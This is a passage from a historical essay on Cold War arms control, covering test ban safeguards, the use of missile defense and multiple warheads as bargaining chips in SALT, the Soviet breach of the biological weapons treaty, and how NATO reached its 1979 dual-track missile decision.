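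The United States kept a reduced program for years. *A Return to U.S. Atmospheric Tests* (1976), an article in the New Zealand student newspaper *Salient*, quotes Pentagon budget hearings in which the goal was still "a prompt capability" to resume testing. The special aircraft went out of service in 1976, but a 1984 agreement kept Johnston Atoll available for atmospheric tests.

The United States never had to use these preparations, because the Soviet Union did not return to atmospheric testing. American readiness may have helped deter it, but the Soviets had other reasons to comply. They could keep developing weapons through underground tests, and open tests would have angered governments they hoped to win over in their quarrel with China. They also kept complying after the 1969 cuts, which suggests that a two-month capability was not essential. The program may still have been worthwhile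 as insurance against renewed Soviet testing.

### Did the safeguards defeat the treaty's purpose?

The three parties stopped testing in the atmosphere but kept competing in nuclear weapons. The ban moved American testing underground without slowing it from its 1950s pace. From 1951 to 1958 the United States conducted 188 tests, about 24 a year, and 22 of them were underground. By official count it had conducted 1,054 by the time it stopped in 1992. Roughly 700 of these came after the treaty, again about 24 a year.

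Underground testing also gained new users. During the 1960s, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Joint Chiefs directed that all weapons under development be tested for their ability to survive nearby nuclear explosions. The Pentagon's nuclear agency, which ran such tests, became central to the arms race.

Critics conclude that the administration gave up the treaty's purpose to get it ratified. Supporters of a complete test ban had wanted to restrain the arms race and make it harder for new countries to build nuclear weapons. Burr and Montford call the limited treaty a sign of a "deeper failure" to achieve those goals, and argue that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The treaty also did not stop China or France, neither of which signed it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and France tested in the atmosphere into the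 1970s.

The order of events weakens the charge against the safeguards. Before the Chiefs set their conditions, the negotiators had left out underground tests and the three governments had signed the treaty. By then the complete ban had failed over inspections. Giving up the safeguards would not have revived it, and might have lost the limited ban too. The limited ban was valuable because it limited fallout. A study completed in 2001 by American health agencies tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States alone.

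This reply is convincing about the treaty, but less so about what came after. The treaty allowed underground tests, and Safeguard A committed the United States to conducting them aggressively. Any later president who wanted to slow testing would have had to explain why he was weakening a commitment that the Senate had relied on. A complete ban may also have been closer than negotiators believed. Had the United States estimated Soviet earthquakes correctly, it could have justified demanding fewer inspections, although the Senate and the Soviet fear of spies would have remained obstacles.

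### The safeguards return in the 1990s

When a complete ban became possible after the Cold War, the Clinton administration reused the method. In August 1995 President Clinton announced six safeguards to accompany the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States signed the following year. They again covered the laboratories, monitoring and readiness to resume testing. Safeguard A became a program for maintaining existing warheads without exploding them, because there would be no permitted tests to continue. Under the sixth safeguard, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer certify an important type of weapon as safe and reliable.

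In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, despite the safeguards offered with it. These safeguards gave skeptics less than the 1963 ones had, because the 1963 treaty still allowed weapons testing underground.

The United States stopped testing anyway, and its readiness again became doubtful. Nearly thirty years after the last American test, Geoffrey Steeves wrote *America's Nuclear Test Readiness Posture* as an Air Force fellow at Los Alamos. He found considerable uncertainty about how quickly the country could resume testing, "or even if" it could.

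## Bargaining chips and unverified promises in the arms talks of the 1970s

The test ban safeguards kept American capabilities in reserve in case an agreement failed. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969, American officials also defended a weapon as something to trade for an agreement. In May 1972 the talks produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defenses against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither limited how many warheads a missile could carry, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to add thousands.

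In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had already given up its biological weapons. It had no way to check whether the Soviet Union would do the same, and the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its program instead.

### How missile defense became a bargaining chip

A weapons program that is losing support can survive as a bargaining chip, because canceling it during talks would give up something the rival might make a concession to stop. This argument is hard to refute, since nobody knows yet what the rival will offer. But a trade can only happen if the rival wants the program stopped and the government wants the rival's concession more than it wants the weapon.

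In March 1969, Nixon announced Safeguard, a missile defense system with 12 planned sites and several hundred interceptor missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, first wanted a working defense against small or accidental attacks, especially one that would protect American missile fields. Opponents doubted that such a complex system would work and feared that it would speed up the arms race. Congress funded only a few sites. By 1972, according to the American briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972*, the full system could not have passed Congress "under any circumstances", and even a four-site version drew support mainly as a bargaining chip.

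Moscow wanted to limit missile defense, and in December 1970 it formally proposed an agreement on defenses alone, which would have left it free to continue its missile buildup. Nixon and Kissinger insisted on limiting missiles as well, and *Nixon and Arms Control* records their argument that Safeguard gave them the leverage to do it. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American records, reports that Moscow conceded on 23 April 1971, agreeing to discuss limits on missiles before the agreement on defenses was complete. The 1972 treaty allowed each side two defensive sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

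This is the best evidence from SALT that a bargaining chip can work. Washington withheld something Moscow wanted, and Moscow gave way on a point it had resisted for months. The concession was limited, because the Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 640 more missile launchers than the United States and replace old missiles with better ones. Soviet leaders had also put off talks in the 1960s until they could negotiate as equals, so by 1972 they may have had less need for more launchers. Historians cannot determine from American records how much Safeguard contributed to the freeze.

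Nixon also kept part of Safeguard, the missile defense system he was using as a bargaining chip. In July 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, sounded out the Americans about banning missile defenses completely. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, wanted to propose a ban at once. Nixon refused because he wanted to keep Safeguard and feared reopening the whole negotiation. The United States finished only one Safeguard site, in North Dakota. Congress voted to shut it down almost as soon as it began operating, and the military took it out of service in February 1976.

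Safeguard was relatively easy to trade because Congress would not have paid for most of it. The administration had another program that worked well and that the Pentagon badly wanted, and it refused to bargain over that program on any terms Moscow might accept.

### Why multiple warheads stayed off the table

In August 1968 the United States began testing missiles that could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. These warheads, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), were a cheap way to add firepower without building more missiles. Officials justified them mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses.

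That justification depended on the Soviet Union building large defenses. Smith pointed out in May 1969 that if Moscow froze its defenses, the threat used to justify the American program would not develop. He proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no new launchers, no multiple warheads and no missile defense. At a White House meeting that summer, he warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

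A ban also had to come early to be verifiable. Satellites and radar could probably detect the flight tests that a new type of missile needed. Once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from a distance whether a missile in its silo held one warhead or several. Checking would have required inspectors on Soviet territory, which Moscow refused to accept.

The two governments let most of this time pass. The invasion of Czechoslovakia came four days after the first American test and stopped the Johnson administration from opening talks that autumn. Nixon did not begin them until November 1969, partly because he first wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, although Moscow had limited influence over North Vietnam's negotiating position. By June 1969 the Americans had tested land-based missiles with multiple warheads seven times and scheduled 21 more tests over the following year.

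In April 1970 each side proposed a ban that favored itself. The American version prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, and required on-site inspections. Under its terms, the United States could have stockpiled a weapon it had already tested many times, while the Soviet Union could not have tested one at all. The Soviet version prohibited production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the American offer to satisfy Congress and to be rejected by Moscow. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, complained to Nixon that the proposal exposed the administration to charges of being unreasonable.

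The Joint Chiefs of Staff had a serious argument against a test moratorium. It would have meant trusting "an unpredictable adversary" without the protections of a treaty, and the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had ended with a surprise series of Soviet tests. Moscow also might not have accepted a fair ban. Its negotiators did not raise the subject in the first round of talks, and a country that is behind in a technology has reason to fear a ban that would keep it behind. But Nixon would not let Smith find out whether Moscow would accept. If Moscow had refused a serious offer, the United States could have gone ahead with its program and lost little.

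### What the freeze did not stop

Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the Interim Agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed multiple warheads. The Soviet Union began testing them in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. Kieninger reports that it then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

Launcher numbers do not show this growth. The 1972 figures are the levels at which the Interim Agreement froze the two forces, and the 1979 figures come from data the two governments exchanged when they signed SALT II.

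| Missile launchers | United States, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1972 | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 1,054 | 1,607 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine | 656 | 740 | 656 | 950 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,347 | 1,710 | 2,348 |

The American total did not change, and the Soviet total rose by one, because the agreement let Moscow replace old land-based missiles with submarine missiles. By 1979, however, 1,046 of the American launchers and 752 of the Soviet ones held missiles with multiple warheads.

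Warhead totals are harder to compare because estimates count different things. In 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, put the number of missile warheads on the permitted forces at about 5,900 for the United States and 3,700 for the Soviet Union. At the start of 1979 American officials, who also counted weapons on bombers, estimated that the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads and bombs and the Soviet Union about 5,000. Kissinger had therefore been right about the American lead in numbers.

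He had paid too little attention to what the Soviet warheads could do. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so each could eventually carry more or bigger warheads. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a missile in its silo, it must use two single-warhead missiles to destroy one enemy missile, but a single missile with eight warheads can destroy four. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis, before it loses its own missiles. In 1969 the American arms control agency had foreseen that 400 large Soviet missiles might carry 3,200 accurate warheads by 1978, about three for every American land-based missile.

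Officials disagreed about how dangerous this was. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, a chapter of its official history, shows that the Pentagon's civilian leaders feared a surprise attack could wipe out the land-based force. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs thought such an attack would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and White House analysts noted that American submarines could still retaliate. The growth in Soviet warheads probably harmed détente more than deterrence, because it let opponents of arms control argue plausibly that SALT had left the United States exposed.

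Kissinger tried to undo the omission. In March 1973 he told an American negotiator that without limits on Soviet multiple warheads there would be "an unbelievable strategic problem". That May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing them on land-based missiles, although the United States had already deployed its own. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it. An American offer to give up multiple warheads might have had some value to Moscow a year earlier, and would have had much more three years earlier. A technological lead becomes less useful as a bargaining chip as the other side catches up, but the leading side is least willing to trade it while the lead is large.

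In November 1974, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. These ceilings were high enough for both countries to keep building.

### The Pentagon's price

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had also told Congress that their support for the 1972 agreements was "predicated upon" money for new weapons. These included the Trident submarine program, a new strategic bomber and cruise missiles, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012).

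Kennedy had struck a similar bargain with the Joint Chiefs in 1963, but his safeguards mostly maintained work that the country was already doing or could resume. Laird and Moorer wanted new weapons, which became difficult to trade. By March 1974, Washington had "nothing left to offer the Soviets", according to a telephone call between Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger that Kieninger quotes. The next month, Kissinger considered giving up either the new bomber or Trident for Soviet concessions. The military had made both a condition of its support for the last agreement, so trading either one would have endangered its support for the next.

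Cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, later obstructed the talks. After Vladivostok, the Soviets wanted to count them under the new ceilings. Ford and Kissinger did not want each missile to count as a launcher, and the Soviets refused to count their new Backfire bomber. Kissinger went to Moscow in January 1976 but failed to settle the two disputes, and the talks stalled until after that year's presidential election. By the end of the decade, the United States planned to put cruise missiles on bombers, on ships, and on land in Western Europe.

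A weapon meant as a bargaining chip can thus outlast the negotiation even if nobody has acted in bad faith. The money that keeps it available also pays for engineers, factories and military plans, which create supporters who want the weapon for its own sake. The military may ask for it in return for accepting limits on something else. The rival may refuse to make concessions for it, or may build its own. None of these difficulties arose with biological weapons, because the United States gave them up before negotiations on the treaty banning them began in earnest.

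### The biological weapons treaty and the Soviet violation

On 25 November 1969 Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons. Officials had concluded that these weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. His order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), separated biological from chemical warfare and renamed what remained of the program "The Biological Research Program". The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the plants to other uses.

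Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons worldwide, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. According to Leitenberg's written testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The final treaty banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, and it came into force in March 1975.

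At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program. Three ministries and Biopreparat, a new organization that posed as civilian, ran 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the workforce at 65,000. Seven or eight of the plants were kept ready for wartime and could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

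By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents and the means to deliver them. Its scientists also tried to genetically engineer germs that would defeat vaccines and antibiotics, but the stockpiles still held only conventional strains.

Historians know much more about what the Soviet biological weapons program did than about why Soviet leaders approved it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen scientists from the program and obtained Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Those papers prove that Gorbachev knew of the program while denying it to Western leaders, but they do not cover the original decision. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, places that decision between 1969 and 1971 and notes that Russia still keeps the documents from that time secret.

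His reconstruction gives much of the credit to an ambitious biologist, Yuri Ovchinnikov. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected it. Ovchinnikov saw that money for weapons could help Soviet biology catch up, and he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum urging a program based on the new techniques. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989 and knew of the memorandum only through friends. Still, most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had been the program's most influential advocate.

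If that is right, Nixon's decision did little to restrain Moscow, and American weapons were not the main reason for the Soviet expansion. But Ovchinnikov could argue that the Pentagon was bound to use genetic engineering for weapons, and the United States had made this fear more believable. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research. After November 1969 a double agent passed on the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons program. The operation stopped in 1971, when the White House and the CIA learned of this.

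The effect of the deception remains uncertain. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their book that the deception might have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since Soviet leaders might have broken the treaty anyway but chosen to make more anthrax because of what they had heard. There is no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers.

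### What a hedge would have required

A government hedging against Soviet cheating would have put most of its effort into detection and defense. The most useful measures would have been monitoring, one of the four safeguards of 1963, and research on vaccines and protective equipment. Readiness to resume production would have added little, because the United States did not want the weapons and did not know it had any reason to resume.

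American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite images, but a germ weapons factory can look much like a vaccine factory. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Pasechnik defected.

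Inspections might have helped, although the British provisions would probably have lost the treaty Soviet support. Inspectors would also have needed access to military laboratories as well as declared civilian sites, and that access later proved hard to get. American and British officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to end the program, without success. Russia admitted the violation in 1992 and promised access to its military sites, but talks on carrying out the promise collapsed in 1996. Western aid opened the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified.

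Nixon gave up the American biological weapons program before anyone could try trading it for Soviet inspections. It might have been worth something as a bargaining chip, because the Soviet program was doing badly in the late 1960s and one of its scientists later recalled that commanders had considered ending it. But Soviet leaders had refused inspections even for nuclear weapons, which mattered far more to them. Keeping the American program for bargaining could also have strengthened Ovchinnikov's case.

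The direct loss to the United States seems to have been small. It gave up weapons it did not value, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles, and Soviet bombers could not have delivered biological weapons to any part of the United States except Alaska. A small loss weakens the case for a hedge. In the earlier illustrative calculation, negotiating alone led to a loss of 20 if the rival proved unwilling. If that loss is only 3, negotiating alone becomes the best policy whenever the chance of a willing rival is above one in five.

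The risk to others was greater. Soviet biological weapons could have reached China as well as NATO forces and cities in Europe, and Western armies might have faced modified germs that their vaccines did not stop. An accident could also have spread disease in peacetime. During an open-air test in 1972, smallpox infected a scientist on a passing research ship, and five of the eleven people who caught it from that scientist died.

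American officials had also judged biological weapons to be of little use based on what the weapons could do in 1969. Within four years, scientists had learned to transfer genes between organisms, and Soviet planners were building a program around that ability. The American judgment may have remained correct, since no army used the new strains, but American officials had no way to know whether the Soviets still shared it.

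### The end of SALT

President Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It lowered the ceiling on launchers and bombers to 2,250, which would have forced the Soviet Union to retire about 250. The ceiling on missiles with multiple warheads exceeded the number either country had, so both could deploy more. The treaty restricted new types of missile but allowed the United States to build Trident.

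The treaty needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, where critics of détente had complained for years about Soviet missiles. In September the administration announced that it had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. The brigade had been there since 1962, but the news still hurt the treaty. In December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

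Both governments nonetheless said they would keep to the main limits, and for several years they largely did. In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded one of them by deploying another bomber armed with cruise missiles.

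## How NATO built the 1979 dual-track decision

The SALT agreements limited the weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union could use to strike each other. They left out what diplomats called "grey area" systems, the Soviet missiles and bombers that could reach Western Europe but not America. In December 1979 NATO applied the Harmel doctrine to these systems by deciding both to station new American missiles in Europe and to propose talks on missiles of this kind. The allies did not settle whether NATO would give up all the new missiles if the talks succeeded.

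### The SS-20 and Schmidt's complaint

The SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads, was more accurate and had a longer range than the older missiles aimed at Western Europe. NATO had no similar missile on land. The United States had removed its last ones after the Cuban missile crisis. Barton explains in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies* that the alliance relied instead on aging British and American bombers that might no longer get through Soviet air defenses.

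On 28 October 1977 Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, raised the problem in a lecture at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. In the following months he repeatedly argued that SALT had dealt with the balance between the superpowers but nobody had dealt with the nuclear balance in Europe. He told the British prime minister, James Callaghan, that grey area weapons were strategic for Europeans even if Americans did not see them that way. *Britain, European Security and the Cold War, 1976–9* (Okamoto, 2014) traces this argument through the British archives.

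Schmidt feared what strategists called decoupling, the separation of Europe's defense from the American nuclear arsenal. NATO planned to answer an attack in steps, from conventional forces to nuclear weapons based in Europe and finally to American strategic forces. In October 1978 the West German diplomat Klaus Blech described to American officials how this sequence could break, in a scenario that Lutsch quotes from the American record in *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*. Blech said that in a nuclear war in Europe, NATO would run out of longer-range weapons there before the Soviet Union did, and would have to decide whether to use strategic forces well before Moscow faced the same choice. An American president might shrink from that decision, and Soviet leaders might count on that hesitation.

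British officials thought Schmidt was exaggerating. They believed the SS-20 had not fundamentally changed the military balance, and that talk of a separate European balance could cause decoupling. Fred Mulley, the defense secretary, called the German search for parity "practically impossible, politically divisive and militarily unnecessary". Michael Quinlan, the leading British official on nuclear strategy, still wanted new missiles because he believed NATO needed a step between battlefield nuclear weapons and strategic forces, whether or not the Soviet Union had the SS-20. This difference between Schmidt and Quinlan mattered later, when governments had to say what would make the missiles unnecessary.

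### The neutron bomb and the American review

In October 1977 NATO's Nuclear Planning Group set up a High Level Group under an American official, David McGiffert, to study the alliance's nuclear weapons in Europe. By the spring of 1978 its members agreed on an "evolutionary upward adjustment" in longer-range forces, but the Carter administration did not endorse this conclusion. Several pressures, including Schmidt's speech and the neutron bomb affair, then made the issue hard for Washington to dismiss, according to *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009), a collection of declassified American documents.

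The neutron bomb was a warhead designed to kill with radiation and cause less blast damage. It provoked a public outcry in Europe, and in April 1978 Carter put off producing it, embarrassing allied leaders who had been prepared to support it. Lutsch found that Schmidt's government worked to postpone deployment indefinitely while keeping up the appearance of agreeing in principle. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later told Callaghan that the episode had suffered from "totally inadequate Alliance consultation", and that Carter was determined not to repeat it.

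In June 1978 Carter ordered an interagency study to prepare for consultations with the allies. The order, Brzezinski (1978), in *Long-Range Theater Nuclear Capabilities and Arms Control*, became known as Presidential Review Memorandum 38, or PRM-38. By August officials had set out four options:

- **A reinforced status quo.** Officials thought this a "completely inadequate" response to West German concerns.
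- **Arms control alone.** They doubted that it could restrain Soviet deployments.
- **Deployment alone.** This could bring on a serious downturn in East–West relations, and West German politics would not allow it.
- **Deployment and arms control together.** They found much less serious drawbacks here.

Officials also compared the weapons NATO might deploy. *Possible Long Range Theater Nuclear Modernization* (1978), a heavily censored section of the review, lists candidates including aircraft, submarine missiles, cruise missiles launched from land, sea or air, and a longer-range version of the Pershing missile already in West Germany. Submarines on patrol were almost impossible to find, so their missiles were the most likely to survive an attack. But allied publics could not see these missiles, while missiles on land, though more vulnerable, would be a "direct and visible link" between an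 attack on NATO territory and danger to the Soviet homeland.

The preference for visible weapons makes sense only if reassurance was a large part of their purpose. Okamoto reports that the review did not treat the SS-20 as a serious military threat in itself. A State Department briefing paper of August 1978 said that West Germany, the strongest military power in Western Europe, had renounced nuclear weapons and might "never be wholly satisfied with American nuclear guarantees", so it needed periodic reassurance, some of it concrete. In a memo that month, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, an American staff member complained that nobody was thinking about how to fight a nuclear campaign in Europe, but he admitted he was guessing because he had not followed the review. Brzezinski's later testimony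 is better evidence. He said he was never persuaded that the missiles were militarily necessary, but reluctantly accepted that Washington needed them to win European support for SALT.

By the end of September the White House had chosen to pursue deployment and arms control together.

### Which should come first, and where the missiles would go

The British doubted that NATO should negotiate early. In talks with American officials that October, they argued that the alliance would be in a weak bargaining position until it had missiles of its own. They also worried that arms control would give reluctant allies "an excuse not to go ahead" with deployment. A third concern was that talks on European weapons might expand to include Britain's own nuclear force. Okamoto concludes that this concern was critical, although British diplomats preferred not to press it on their allies. The foreign secretary,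 David Owen, thought that the prospect of NATO missiles alone might persuade Moscow to negotiate, but he could not convince the Ministry of Defence.

The West Germans wanted both policies to proceed together, but they would accept new land-based nuclear missiles only if other NATO countries did too. Otherwise West Germany would be the only country in continental Europe with missiles able to hit the Soviet Union, and might be isolated in the alliance and exposed to Soviet pressure. Blech said his country's "eternal problem" was that it had to be strong enough to beat the Russians "but weaker than Luxembourg".

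Schmidt was less certain than his public statements suggested. When Callaghan asked him on 19 October why he wanted grey area weapons in the next round of SALT, he replied that he was not sure he did. He said one possibility was for NATO to build and deploy such weapons and then offer to stop in return for Soviet reductions.

Carter, Callaghan, Schmidt and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, discussed the problem in Guadeloupe on 5 and 6 January 1979. Carter had wanted the meeting but preferred that the Europeans appear to lead. Schmidt told the others that a recent NATO exercise had appalled him because its scenario confined the fighting to Germany, and that the alliance's strategy had a "missing link". He also pressed for stability with Moscow. Carter wrote in his notes that he was "somewhat concerned" about Schmidt's "attitude toward appeasing the Soviets". The leaders made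 no firm decision on missiles, although historians have often credited the summit with settling the general approach.

In April the alliance created a Special Group on Arms Control, also under an American chairman, to work alongside the High Level Group. In London on 11 May, Schmidt told Margaret Thatcher, the new prime minister, that the two groups should proceed in parallel. Her defense secretary, Francis Pym, wanted the High Level Group to finish first and thought it pointless to discuss arms control before then. Schmidt also tightened his condition about other hosts. Another country without its own nuclear weapons had to accept the missiles, and British bases would not count because Britain had long had nuclear weapons that could reach Moscow. Schmidt asked that nobody record this exchange, and Thatcher agreed, but her officials recorded it anyway in the *Partial Record of the Prime Minister's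 Discussions with the Federal German Chancellor* (1979).

*Conflict and cooperation in intra-alliance nuclear politics* (Spohr Readman, 2011) concludes from the archives of several NATO members that the decision owed most to Schmidt and that the United States did not truly lead. This fits the period up to Guadeloupe well but the rest of 1979 less well, since Americans chaired both groups, drafted the High Level Group's report and argued down the allies who wanted to wait.

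### Why 572 missiles

The High Level Group proposed 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with one warhead. The Pershing II was fast enough to hit what the group called "time-urgent targets". Burr takes this to mean Soviet missile sites, and thinks NATO planners may have considered striking them first. The cruise missiles were slower but could attack a wider range of targets. Both could reach Soviet territory, so the Soviet Union would no longer be a "sanctuary" from which it could fire on Europe without risking retaliation from Europe.

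The group avoided a small force because it thought a "token build-up" would not convince Moscow that NATO had closed the gap in its options, or give Soviet leaders "the necessary incentive" to negotiate seriously. It also chose not to match the Soviet Union, which American officials expected to have about 3,900 warheads on its intermediate-range forces by the mid-1980s, roughly seven times NATO's 572. A force as large as the Soviet one might suggest that NATO could fight a nuclear war in Europe without American strategic weapons, and the missiles were supposed to prevent that separation. PRM-38 had contained the same warning a year earlier.

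These arguments would have supported any force of several hundred missiles, and censors have removed almost all of the deployment plan from the released report. The documents therefore do not show why the group settled on exactly 572.

The choice of countries followed more directly from Schmidt's condition. All the Pershing IIs would go to West Germany, replacing an older, shorter-range Pershing. The cruise missiles would go to West Germany, Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy. Italy volunteered late, when Belgium and the Netherlands were already hesitating. Without Italy, Schmidt might not have had another non-nuclear host he could count on.

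Under the plan, the United States would also reduce its nuclear warheads in Europe by 1,000. The 572 new warheads had to fit within the lower total, so about 1,572 older ones would be removed. NATO asked for nothing from Moscow in return, although in 1968 most of its members had ruled out one-sided reductions in the alliance's strength. The United States gave up little, because the older warheads were outdated and the Pentagon had wanted to remove them for years. But the withdrawal let European governments tell voters that the number of nuclear weapons on the continent would fall.

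### What officials knew of Soviet motives

The alliance made these choices without knowing why the Soviet Union had built the SS-20. Some Western officials saw it as a means of blackmail, since it seemed to go far beyond what defense required. In August 1979 Arva Floyd, an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, instead traced the missile to "deep-seated and traditional" Soviet views about defending the homeland. He thought Soviet planners hoped to destroy NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe with a conventional air offensive, and wanted the SS-20 as insurance in case the offensive failed.

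In Floyd's explanation, the SS-20 was meant to destroy NATO's nuclear forces early in a war, which made it dangerous even if Soviet leaders thought of it as defensive. His explanation also implied that Moscow would see NATO's plan as a threat. Floyd expected NATO's new missiles to give Soviet leaders an "uneasy sense" that the alliance was preparing to challenge them in a class of weapons where they had long been unrivaled. He predicted that they would try to protect the SS-20 and delay NATO's deployment with a simple proposal, such as a freeze, designed to rally opposition in Western Europe.

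On 6 October, much as Floyd had predicted, Leonid Brezhnev offered to reduce the number of medium-range weapons in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed no new ones. He did not say whether the Soviet Union would go on deploying the SS-20. NATO would have had to give up its whole program in return for a cut of unstated size, perhaps in older missiles that the SS-20 was already replacing.

Floyd's estimate gave the alliance little reason to change its plan, because the plan did not depend on the Soviets having aggressive intentions. In November David Aaron, the White House representative, told the NATO ambassadors that Washington did not believe decoupling had occurred, but that the danger was that Soviet leaders might come to think it had "and begin to act accordingly". They could come to think so whatever they had intended when they built the missile. Still, a government that takes Floyd's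 view seriously should also ask how its own deployment will affect a nervous rival. The intelligence section of PRM-38 examined how Moscow might respond militarily, but according to Burr it did not consider the effect on American–Soviet relations as a whole.

### The allies who wanted to wait

The chairs of the two groups prepared an Integrated Decision Document combining the groups' recommendations, and the allies' ambassadors debated it in November. American officials had foreseen the main difficulty in April, when they warned that some governments, to calm opposition at home, might try to make deployment "hostage to the outcome of arms control negotiations".

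On 28 November the Danish ambassador, Anker Svart, proposed that NATO postpone the decision for six months and meanwhile demand an immediate freeze on the SS-20 and the new Soviet bomber. Nobody supported him. The British ambassador saw military, political and diplomatic disadvantages in delay. The West German ambassador warned that Americans might conclude Europeans did not care about defending Europe.

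The Dutch proposal was more serious. Dries van Agt's government faced strong resistance in parliament and in its own cabinet. It suggested that NATO agree to produce the missiles but decide on deployment only after reviewing the results of negotiations. Aaron called separating the two decisions "artificial and simply not feasible". He said the White House could not ask Congress to pay for missiles that the allies had not agreed to deploy.

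Under the American plan, the missiles would arrive unless governments agreed to stop them, whereas the Dutch plan would keep them in the United States unless governments agreed to send for them. Moscow could have hoped to prevent that agreement simply by keeping the talks going. The Dutch reasonably answered that a government without a parliamentary majority could not make a believable promise in any case. If NATO had forced the issue, it might have lost a member's participation.

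The ministers who met in Brussels on 12 December let Belgium and the Netherlands join the decision with reservations. Belgium would accept its missiles if the arms talks had made no progress after six months. The Netherlands would wait two years before deciding. France, which stayed outside NATO's military structure, did not attend.

### The terms of the offer

NATO's communiqué (1979) described "two parallel and complementary approaches". On the arming track, ministers committed to deploying all 572 missiles. On the negotiating track, the United States would propose talks with the Soviet Union as soon as possible, within the next round of SALT. The first aim was to limit land-based missiles of this class. The limits had to be verifiable and give both countries equal ceilings and equal rights.

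Equal limits demanded more of Moscow than they appeared to, because Soviet missiles were already in place and NATO's were only planned. Any equal ceiling low enough to matter would make the Soviet Union destroy weapons in exchange for limits on American weapons that did not yet exist. British and French nuclear forces would remain outside the talks, so Moscow could not count them against its own.

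The communiqué set no deadline, but the production schedule created one because the first missiles would be ready in 1983. This gave negotiators almost four years. It also gave the threat more weight than a date chosen by diplomats would have, since postponing deployment would mean interrupting a program already under way. But for most of that time NATO would have no deployed missiles to trade, as the British had warned, and Soviet leaders could wait to see whether European voters stopped the deployment without Moscow conceding anything. The Belgian and Dutch reservations made waiting more attractive. Belgium's condition in particular gave Moscow a reason to offer just enough progress to keep the missiles out.

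For the offer to work as leverage, Soviet concessions also had to be able to change NATO's plans. The ministers therefore wrote in the communiqué that success in the talks could "modify the scale" of NATO's needs, and that they would examine those needs "in the light of concrete results". Schelling thought every threat required such a promise. But the ministers did not specify how much NATO would give up for a given Soviet reduction.

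### The unanswered question of zero

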